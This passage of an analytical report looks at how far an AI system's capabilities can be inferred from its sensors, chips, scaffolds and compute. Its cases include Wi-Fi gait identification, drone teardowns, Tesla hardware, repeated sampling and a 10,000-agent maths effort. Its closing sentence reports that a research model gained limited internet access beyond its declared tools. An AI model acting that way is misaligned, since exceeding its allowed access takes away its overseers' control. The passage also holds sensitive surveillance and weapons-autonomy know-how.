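All the tasks in the table have about ten possible answers, so each answer needs only three or four bits. Transcribing an open conversation takes far more. But short answers can still be sensitive. If errors are independent, a system that gets 91% of digits right would get a whole 16-digit card number right about 22% of the time (0.91¹⁶). At 65% accuracy, the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

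Davis and colleagues recovered comprehensible speech at 4,000 frames per second. Sami and colleagues later cited 5,000 readings per second as the minimum for an intelligible signal, but they did not attempt open speech, and their figure is a rule of thumb about what listeners need rather than a proven limit.

### People in Wi-Fi signals

A person walking through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel through it. Wi-Fi devices measure the signal to send data more reliably, and many regularly send the router a compressed summary of these measurements, called beamforming feedback. The feedback is unencrypted, so any Wi-Fi device in range can record it.

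A router's data sheet doesn't indicate that its Wi-Fi feedback can be used to identify people. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking through a room and got usable feedback from 161 of them. They trained a model on 80% of the recordings of normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the walker 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower with a receiver in the neighbouring room, and the model could still identify people who were walking fast or carrying a crate.

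The conditions were favourable because everyone walked the same path, the researchers had asked them not to wear baggy clothes, and the model only had to choose among people it had trained on. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on another Wi-Fi identification system, warns that accuracy on a closed set of people gives an incomplete view of performance. When Todt and colleagues trained the model on one receiver position and tested it on another, accuracy mostly fell below 5%.

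Other recent work is less encouraging about identifying people this way. *XGait* (2026) reports 38.9% accuracy from Wi-Fi and 64% from sound in a home test with 19 people. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (2026) describes unfamiliar people and rooms as a central challenge for Wi-Fi sensing in general.

Identifying several people who are walking at once is harder still. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (2026) examines whether the problem is underdetermined on cheap sensors, meaning that different combinations of people can produce the same readings. If so, better software couldn't tell those combinations apart, just as it can't tell an 80 Hz tone from a 280 Hz tone when both produce identical readings.

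Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a signal lacks the information, because a model may fail to use what is there. Todt and colleagues also tested the fuller signal measurements from which devices calculate the feedback. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't contain more information about a person's identity than those measurements do. Yet the same simple type of model scored only 82.4% on the fuller measurements, and another team's method, with processing designed for such data, did better. Compressing the measurements into feedback may have helped the simple model by removing noise. The comparison between the two signals isn't exact, because the researchers recorded them over separate networks and used fewer frequencies for the fuller one.

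### Locating a photograph

Ordinary inputs can also contain more information than their labels suggest. A photograph can reveal where it was taken even after someone deletes the coordinates that a phone may have stored in its file. A model that has learned how road markings, plants, buildings and writing vary around the world can use those in the picture, including any writing, to infer the location.

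In 2023, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford University described PIGEON, a model that locates street-level images from their content alone. It placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 km of the right spot. A circle of that radius covers about 2,000 square kilometres, so a random guess on land would succeed about once in 76,000 tries. PIGEON's result is still a lower bound on what AI can do with such images. It doesn't mean that a model can locate every photograph, because a blank wall or a close-up of a common object may contain almost no information about where it is.

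### Joining a signal to other data

The data-processing inequality assumes that a program has no other source of information about X. If it has one, the limit depends on what the two sources reveal together, which can be much more than either reveals alone. For example, a recording encrypted with a perfect cipher reveals nothing about the words without its key, and the key reveals nothing about them by itself, but the two together give the whole recording.

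In the Wi-Fi study, the signal can show that the person walking past is the same one as last week, but it doesn't contain a name. Todt and colleagues point out that a phone's network identifier could label the recordings made while its owner was carrying it. The system could then recognise the owner even when they had deliberately left the phone at home. Linking the identifier to a name would take another record, such as a customer account.

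### The microphone in Nest Secure

All of this assumes that the sensor list is complete. In early February 2019, Google told owners of Nest Secure, a home alarm system, that they could now use it to talk to Google's voice assistant. That requires a microphone, which the published specifications didn't list. 9to5Google reported that the original store listing named motion, proximity and tamper detection. The system had been on sale for 18 months, according to the Daily Herald's *Google forgot to notify customers it put microphones in Nest security systems*.

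*Google Admits ‘Error’ After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users* (Meyer, 2019) reports that Google said it had never meant the microphone to be a secret and called leaving it out of the specifications "an error on our part". The company said it had installed the microphone for possible future features, such as detecting broken glass. It also said that the microphone had never been on and would work only if users enabled it. Fortune (2019) reports that a privacy group still asked the US Federal Trade Commission to take action aimed at making Google give up Nest.

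The alarms already in people's homes had a microphone, contrary to their specification, so a software update was enough to let them respond to speech. Before the announcement, a careful buyer might have concluded from the specification that the alarm couldn't do this.

### Excluding by information instead of by label

The safe way to rule out a capability is to check what information the sensor's signal contains and what other data someone could combine with it. The lack of a microphone is weak evidence that a device can't pick up speech. The same caution applies to claims that a car can't perceive something because it has cameras but no lidar.

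An analyst should start from the raw signal at the fastest rate that software can set, because the default rate may be much lower, as with the vacuum's lidar. A stricter limit applies if someone can obtain only the processed output. The vacuum's floor plan, for example, probably contains no trace of what anyone said, so no later processing could recover it.

A system's sensors can rule out some capabilities however far AI advances. Suppose a thermostat takes one 16-bit temperature reading per hour and has no other sensors or connections. It takes in at most 384 bits a day, the equivalent of 48 characters of plain text, so no model could use its readings to transcribe an arbitrary day's conversation. But the label "thermostat" doesn't rule out that the readings reveal whether anyone was at home, because a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit.

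## What does taking a device apart reveal about its AI?

A teardown, which means taking a device apart to identify its components, can reveal parts that the published specifications leave out. Before February 2019, for example, anyone who opened a Nest Secure alarm could have found a microphone that its specifications didn't list. A teardown shows which chips, memory, sensors and radio links a device has. It usually doesn't show what software the device runs or what its models have learned, and many capabilities depend on these.

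### Identifying the parts

Most chips carry printed markings that an investigator can match to the maker's documentation. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate reported finding a small computer in the debris of a Russian S-71M cruise missile. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches the marking TE980M-A1 to Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX 16 GB, a module intended mainly for commercial robots and computer vision. Anyone who knows the part can look up its memory (16 gigabytes) and its peak speed (157 trillion operations per second). Markings can also give a date. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the missile's module dated from March 2025, so Russia must have installed it after that.

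The same method identifies sensors and radios. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* describes a June 2025 teardown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The drone contained a Jetson Orin, a Sony camera sensor, a rangefinder, a solid-state drive, a single satellite-navigation module, and a modem for mobile phone networks with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. Accounts of a teardown can disagree even about the parts. This one describes the computer as a Leetop A203, while TechSpot gives the board as a Leetop A603.

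The GUR's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), a public database entry, gives the name, maker and maker's country of a Jetson module in another drone, but nothing about its software. A drone's program and trained parameters are data on a drive or in memory, which investigators can copy if the storage survives the crash and isn't encrypted. Otherwise, they can't tell apart two modules with identical hardware but different programs.

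### How fast a chip can run a language model

The firmest bound from a parts list is on how fast a device can run a language model of a given size without outside help. It rests on the same relation that outsiders use to estimate a closed model's size from its speed. The chip's fast internal memory holds only a few megabytes, so it must read almost all the active parameters, or weights, from main memory again for each token. When a model writes one token at a time for one user:

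tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from main memory each second. Nvidia gives the bandwidth of the Orin NX 16 GB as 102.4 billion bytes per second. A model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 16 billion bytes, so the limit is:

102.4 / 16 = 6.4 tokens per second

Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so at its advertised peak the chip could do the arithmetic for nearly 10,000 tokens per second. Arithmetic therefore isn't what limits its speed, and the operations per second that makers like to advertise are a poor guide to how fast a small device can run a chatbot.

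| Model on an Orin NX 16 GB | Bits per parameter | Bytes read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 16 billion | 6.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 | 4 billion | 26 |
| Mixture of experts, 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 4 | 1.5 billion | 68 |
| 1 billion parameters | 4 | 0.5 billion | 205 |

Real speeds are lower, because the chip also has to read its notes on the earlier text and rarely reaches its full bandwidth.

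The limit matters most for systems that reason before they act. At 26 tokens per second, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes about six and a half minutes, which is far too long for a drone closing in on a moving truck.

As the table shows, a developer can raise the bound without changing the hardware. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples it but lowers quality somewhat. Using a smaller model raises it further, and small models have been improving quickly, so a chip that could run only a weak model last year may run a good one now. Having a small model draft tokens for the main one also raises the bound.

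Even the amount of memory doesn't strictly limit the size of the model, because the device could read the weights from a drive. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 billion bytes, more than twice what the Orin NX can hold in memory. If the drive delivers 3.5 billion bytes per second, each token takes ten seconds, which might be acceptable for a report written overnight.

A network link removes the bound, because a data centre can then do the computing. An analyst has to account for every radio in the device before using the formula.

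The bound also excludes very little for systems that only need to recognise objects. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the V2U apparently runs YOLOv5, a freely available network that finds objects in images. The largest standard version has about 87 million parameters, or 174 million bytes at 16 bits each. Reading them all once per image, at 30 images per second, takes about 5 billion bytes per second, a twentieth of the Orin NX's bandwidth. Much cheaper computers can do similar work. According to *Ukranian Drones*, an account of autonomous weapons in the war, drones with autonomous features often run on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer.

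The absence of a powerful chip is therefore weak evidence that a drone lacks AI. Bondar judges that the Orion, a large Russian drone, is conventionally piloted, partly because Ukrainian specialists who took Orions apart found no advanced onboard computer. That judgement may well be right, since the drones also made no visible attempt to evade air defences. But the missing computer alone rules out only onboard AI that needs a lot of computing power.

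### Nvidia modules in Russian drones

A drone can use an Nvidia Jetson module to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, to stay on a target that a pilot has chosen, or to look for targets itself. Finding the module doesn't show which of these the drone does. Nvidia sells the modules to students and start-ups for many purposes, and they are easy to get through resellers despite US export controls.

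People often draw stronger conclusions than this. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), states that the module "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation". The database's contents are not the OECD's official views. The missile probably does use some AI, since a simpler computer could handle following coordinates, but the module alone doesn't show what the AI does.

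The key findings in Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* make a stronger claim about the drone's AI than the body of the report does. They state that a Jetson TX2 module enables the Lancet-3 to "autonomously seek and track specific objects". The body calls the AI capabilities "purported", describes a ground operator who controls the drone, and explains that Russian designers *can* program such modules to help find targets.

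Later evidence about the Lancet mostly suggests human control with some automation. Bondar cites an operator who can switch on an AI feature to refine the drone's aim in the last part of an attack. Lancets were also credited with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's, though hitting such a fast target might suggest that the AI was steering. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still relied on people to distinguish targets.

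The Jetson module found in a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, has been interpreted in two quite different ways, both compatible with the hardware. TechSpot reports a Ukrainian general's claim that the drone picks its own targets, although the listed parts include a radio modem. Analysts cited by UNITED24 Media thought the module guided the drone onto its target at the end of the flight, like the seeker in a missile.

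Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has also examined downed Russian drones. *Ukranian Drones* cites the firm's work as evidence that Russia is adopting AI-enhanced weapons. This conclusion is broader and safer than the claim that any particular drone chooses whom to attack.

The case for autonomy in the V2U is stronger because it rests partly on what the drone lacks. The GUR first inferred from the drone's single satellite-navigation module that it "probably" didn't rely on satellites, and presumed that it navigated by camera instead. A pilot could also steer it through its modem. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had such modems but that those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered the later drones in flight.

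Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. But the incident happened before the earliest interceptions of V2Us without modems. If the seven drones had modems, like the V2Us intercepted the following month, pilots could have redirected them.

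The best-documented case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians near a gas station. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* reports that Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones in such attacks had Nvidia modules and no antennas. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a similar inference from a Molniya that contained only a camera and a computer. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

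If a drone has neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable, a remote pilot can't be flying it. It might still be heading for preset coordinates, though, and using its camera only to stay on course. Investigators used the drone's software to tell whether it was doing this or choosing a target itself. The module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that, according to Ukrainian officials, showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. The officials said people sent the drone to a particular gas station, and it was to choose the exact target there.

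Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the strongest evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The code seems to be even stronger evidence, since a drone that only followed coordinates would not need a list of targets.

The evidence has gaps, and the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. New York Times reporters photographed modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. But Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone also hit a wall on its way to the gas station, so its flight can't show which target it would have picked.

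### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A widely repeated claim about an earlier weapon was based on much less evidence. In March 2021, a United Nations Panel of Experts published a report on violations of the arms embargo on Libya. According to the report, when forces allied with the general Khalifa Haftar were retreating from Tripoli in 2020, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and their supply convoys. The report described the drones as either remotely operated combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM.

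The passage then described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

Journalists noticed the passage about two months later. *New Scientist* reported that drones might have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets dropped the "might", including the *New York Post*, which claimed in a headline that a killer drone had hunted down a human target without being told to.

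The panel had not reported that. It described what the weapon was programmed to be able to do, but didn't specify whether anyone used the autonomous mode in the attacks. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control. The sentence about the attacks covers several kinds of drone, so it doesn't establish which of them hit the convoys. The report also doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. In June 2021, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in the report contradicts him.

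A Kargu-2 may have attacked someone autonomously in Libya. To establish that one did, investigators would have needed evidence about a particular strike, such as the drone's stored records or proof that it had no working radio link at the time. Recovering a Kargu-2 would not have been enough, because the same hardware can attack autonomously or under an operator's control.

### Tesla's self-driving hardware

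In the drone cases, people saw hardware that might support a capability and concluded that someone was using that capability. Tesla made a different mistake. On 19 October 2016, the company announced that every car it was making had the hardware needed for full self-driving at a safety level substantially greater than a human driver's. The hardware was eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and an Nvidia computer. Tesla did not yet have software that could drive a car unsupervised, but expected to deliver it through updates.

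The computer turned out to be too weak. In 2019 Tesla began fitting a replacement of its own design, Hardware 3, and again said that its new cars had everything they needed. It offered the new computer free to owners of older cars who had paid for the Full Self-Driving package. Hardware 4, with a faster computer and better cameras, followed in 2023. On an earnings call in January 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought the package. He expected this to be "painful and difficult".

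Tesla also dropped the radar from its main models in 2021 and began removing the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. The 2016 list therefore included a computer that Tesla had to replace and sensors that it later decided it could do without.

Memory bandwidth gives some idea of how tight the limits were. Each of the two main chips in Hardware 3 can read about 68 billion bytes per second from memory, and the cameras deliver 36 images per second. If a network on one chip has to read all its weights for every new set of images, the weights can take up at most 68 / 36 ≈ 1.9 billion bytes. In August 2025, Musk said that Tesla was training a driving network with about ten times as many parameters as before. The calculation shows how a larger network can need more than a computer can provide, even if the computer seemed ample when the company designed it. It doesn't prove that Hardware 3 could never drive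 a car, because engineers can shrink a network or run parts of it less often.

Tesla could not have known in 2016 how much computing was enough, because nobody had built a camera-based system that could do the task. A hardware list can support a lower bound only if some system has already done the task with similar hardware, and even then the new system needs comparable software.

Critics of Tesla claimed the opposite, that cars without lidar could never drive themselves. In 2017 Scott Miller, who led autonomous vehicle integration at General Motors, said that full autonomy with only cameras and radar was not physically possible. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. A camera system has to infer distance from images, so it can misjudge an object it has never seen before.

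Musk replied to such arguments that people drive using their eyes. This is a good argument against physical impossibility, since it shows that visible light usually carries enough information for driving. It doesn't show that Tesla's cameras capture as much of that information as eyes do, or that Tesla's software can use it. Glare and fog are problems for cameras. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

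As of late 2026, neither claim has proved correct. None of the cars Tesla described in 2016 could drive itself with its original computer. But in June 2025, a Tesla without lidar drove itself from the company's Texas factory to a customer's home with nobody inside. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some taxi rides in Austin without an employee in the car, although the news site Electrek reported that company cars were following at least some of them.

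These drives disprove "never", but narrower versions of the claim could still be true. Miller was talking about a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions, and no company has one, with or without lidar. Lidar may also make it much easier to reach a given level of safety. Waymo, whose cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than five years before Tesla took its employees out of the car in Austin.

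### Why inspectors can't easily verify autonomy

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty that would require a person to approve each target. Inspectors could count missiles or measure a drone's range, but the approval step is usually implemented in software.

Two Ukrainian systems described in *Ukranian Drones* show the difficulty. With the Bumblebee drone, a pilot chooses a target and flips a switch, and the drone completes the attack alone even if it loses its radio link. The Underdog, a module that fits onto other companies' drones, works in a similar way. Its early versions could take over for the last 400 metres of an attack on a stationary object. By the fifth version of the software, it could take over for the last 2,000 metres and chase moving vehicles. An inspector who opened either system would find a camera, a computer and a radio. A programmer could remove the need for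 the pilot's approval without changing any of these parts.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who study military technology, argued in 2022 that this makes limits on military AI unusually hard to verify. Inspectors would need to see the software, but governments don't want rivals to study code that might reveal a weapon's weaknesses. A government could also show inspectors one version and install another before a battle.

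Inspectors can rule out some things by examining hardware. If a weapon has no way to receive a signal after launch, nobody can approve or cancel its attack in flight. That doesn't necessarily make it autonomous in the sense that worries campaigners, because an old-fashioned cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates may have no link either. A weapon with a radio might also operate without anyone using the radio. An inspector who examined an early V2U would have found a modem but still not known whether a pilot was choosing the targets.

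Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting what outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or its behaviour. A treaty could, for example, restrict the range or explosive power of drones that can operate without a link. Such a rule would be easier to check, but it would cover some weapons that people control and miss autonomous ones that stay below the limits.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 that governments keep records of each attack instead. The military would store the video, sensor data and operator's commands in secret, but give an international body a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the records and check that they match the code.

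The scheme would expose records that someone had altered, but not ones that were false from the start. An automatic routine could generate a log entry showing that an operator approved a strike, so the records would also have to show that a person was at the controls and had time to look at the target.

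## How far do tools, prompting and extra computing at run time move the bound?

The software around a trained model, which many researchers call a scaffold or harness, can change what the model can do while its parameters stay fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two scaffolds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The other scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With that scaffold, the model scored 99.9% and cost less to run ($19,000 instead of $26,000).

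An analyst who took the first score as the model's limit would have been wrong by 37 points. Prompts, tools, longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of copies of the model can all change a score in this way.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more from a fixed model is to run it again. Suppose that each try solves a problem with probability p, that the tries are independent, and that a reliable checker recognises a correct answer. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

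P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 therefore has a 95% chance of solving the problem within 300 tries. A tester who stopped after ten tries would have a 90% chance of seeing no success, and might conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

Repeated tries can help much less if the 1% is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. It still solves 1% of problems on the first try, but with 300 tries at each problem it solves only about 10%. Tries at the same problem are correlated, because one success shows that the model can solve that problem.

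*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction, which replaces k with an effective number of tries:

k_eff ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tries. In the example ρ is about 0.09, so 300 tries count as roughly 10.6 independent ones, and the first formula gives the right answer of 10%. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 11 in this case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind by treating all the tries at one problem as a cluster.

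Real problems vary more smoothly in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the chance of failure on any single maths problem fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the simple formula predicts. The average failure rate over many problems fell much more slowly, because the model had only a tiny chance of solving some of them. Still, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems in 100 tries, and to 98.4% in 10,000.

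### When there is no reliable checker

Those percentages count a problem as solved if any answer was right, but someone still has to identify the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* tested two common methods, taking a majority vote and having another model rate the answers. Neither could pick out correct answers when they were rare. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra tries make a majority vote more likely to be wrong.

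A checker that makes mistakes also sets a limit. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also passes a share f of the wrong ones. If someone keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, that is about 17%. A bigger budget can't raise it, because k doesn't appear in the formula. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this on two programming benchmarks whose tests miss some bugs. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of tries would let them match a single try by a sufficiently strong model. With the harm done by wrong programs counted, the best number of tries was often below ten.

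Whether success over many tries matters depends on the use. A hacker may need only one success in 300 tries, but an office assistant is useless if it sends 299 wrong emails before a right one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that single-try success is what matters for software that operates a computer. An outsider can't safely infer one figure from the other, because according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), further training can raise a model's single-try score while reducing the share of problems it solves in 256 tries.

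### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lets a model trained with compute C perform as well as a model trained with compute C′ without the technique, the gain is C′/C.

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The highest, more than 3,900, was for training a model to follow instructions, though the same training gave no gain on many other language tests. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. Some techniques made the model much more expensive to run:

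| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| An agent that stores memories and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 |
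| Having a second model choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 |

An analyst could use these figures to adjust a capability boundary. For a technique with a gain of 20, the analyst would compare a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP with the boundary at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This applies only if the models used to fit the boundary didn't have the technique, since otherwise the boundary already includes the gain. The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and warned that a gain on one benchmark doesn't mean the model is better in general.

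Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to reasoning models such as o1. Its central estimate is a gain of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. For one pair of Claude models, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which would be roughly a factor of three each if the total was 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

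### What larger budgets add

The best recent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. The tests below used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
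|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose only slightly, partly because the new token limits were less than double the old ones. On HealthBench, the limit rose more than 600-fold and the score hardly changed, so extra tokens added little with this scaffold. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that point are lower bounds on what they could achieve with more.

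Scores also depend on how the tokens are divided. Splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt, but these results come from just 12 problems.

Some of these gains would be hard to get in practice. Even in runs where the models received no feedback, the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, but a user without a way to check the answers wouldn't know which one to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

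### How much the scaffold matters

Studies seem to disagree about how much effect scaffolds have. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It also cites a comparison in which one model's score changed by nearly 48 points.

Broader studies find smaller effects. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two scaffolds. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the choice of scaffold moved average scores by less than a point either way, about as much as scores changed when a run was repeated.

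These averages are good evidence that a scaffold can't turn a weak model into a strong one. They are less useful for an upper bound, which has to allow for the best scaffold for each model and task. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that neither of its two scaffolds was consistently better across four models. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. If a model solves half of the tasks in a test with each of two scaffolds, but not the same half, someone who can choose the scaffold for each task can get it to solve more than half.

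Scaffolds may help partly by making a model do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that scaffolds with higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 also cost more to run, although it doesn't claim that the spending caused the improvement. Extra work can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with its better scaffold than with the other one on the games it solved with both.

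### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the accompanying dispute over credit, which arose because the company had started work after hearing rumours about related research by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

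OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and passed useful findings between groups. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

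The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens per second, and a single agent would have needed about a century to produce as many at that rate. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply because the agents shared their results instead of working independently.

A specification sheet would have given little hint of this. OpenAI's account doesn't give the model's parameter count or training compute. Many ordinary assistants have the tools it mentions, a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. The number of agents isn't a property of the model, so a sheet describing the model would have left it out. It's unclear how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI hasn't reported how far a single agent or a small team would have got. OpenAI does call the model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and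 nearly 100 of its agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

### A language model in control of a humanoid robot

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task for five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then scored it in new rooms with different details. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, including every episode of playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

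Connecting a model to a new tool can reveal a skill that published descriptions don't mention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier version of the model, lists computer use, software engineering, science and several other strengths, but not robotics. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the model's skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

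Two months before that launch, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Claude plays robotics* that current models "cannot control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy", a separate network that turns simple commands into joint movements. In their tests, no model got a G1 to stand up from the floor. They calculated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while a language model could issue fewer than one.

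That speed limit applies only if the model chooses every movement itself. A model can instead write a program that sends the commands, and Berman and colleagues found that several models could keep a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds this way. The same model could look weak or strong depending on how they connected it to the robot. An outsider would therefore need to know the control interface as well as the model's speed. The July and November tests used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the change came from better models.

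Success in a simulation is also weaker evidence about real homes and factories. None of the models in the November test got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model remained unreliable at moving objects within a robot's hand, and that its delays and heavy token use limited practical control. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on many separate robot tests, given a good scaffold and a large enough budget, but lists recovery from failure, cost and safety among the remaining problems.

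### Declared and actual tool access

A tool list describes the tools the developer meant a system to have, but the system may be able to reach more. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

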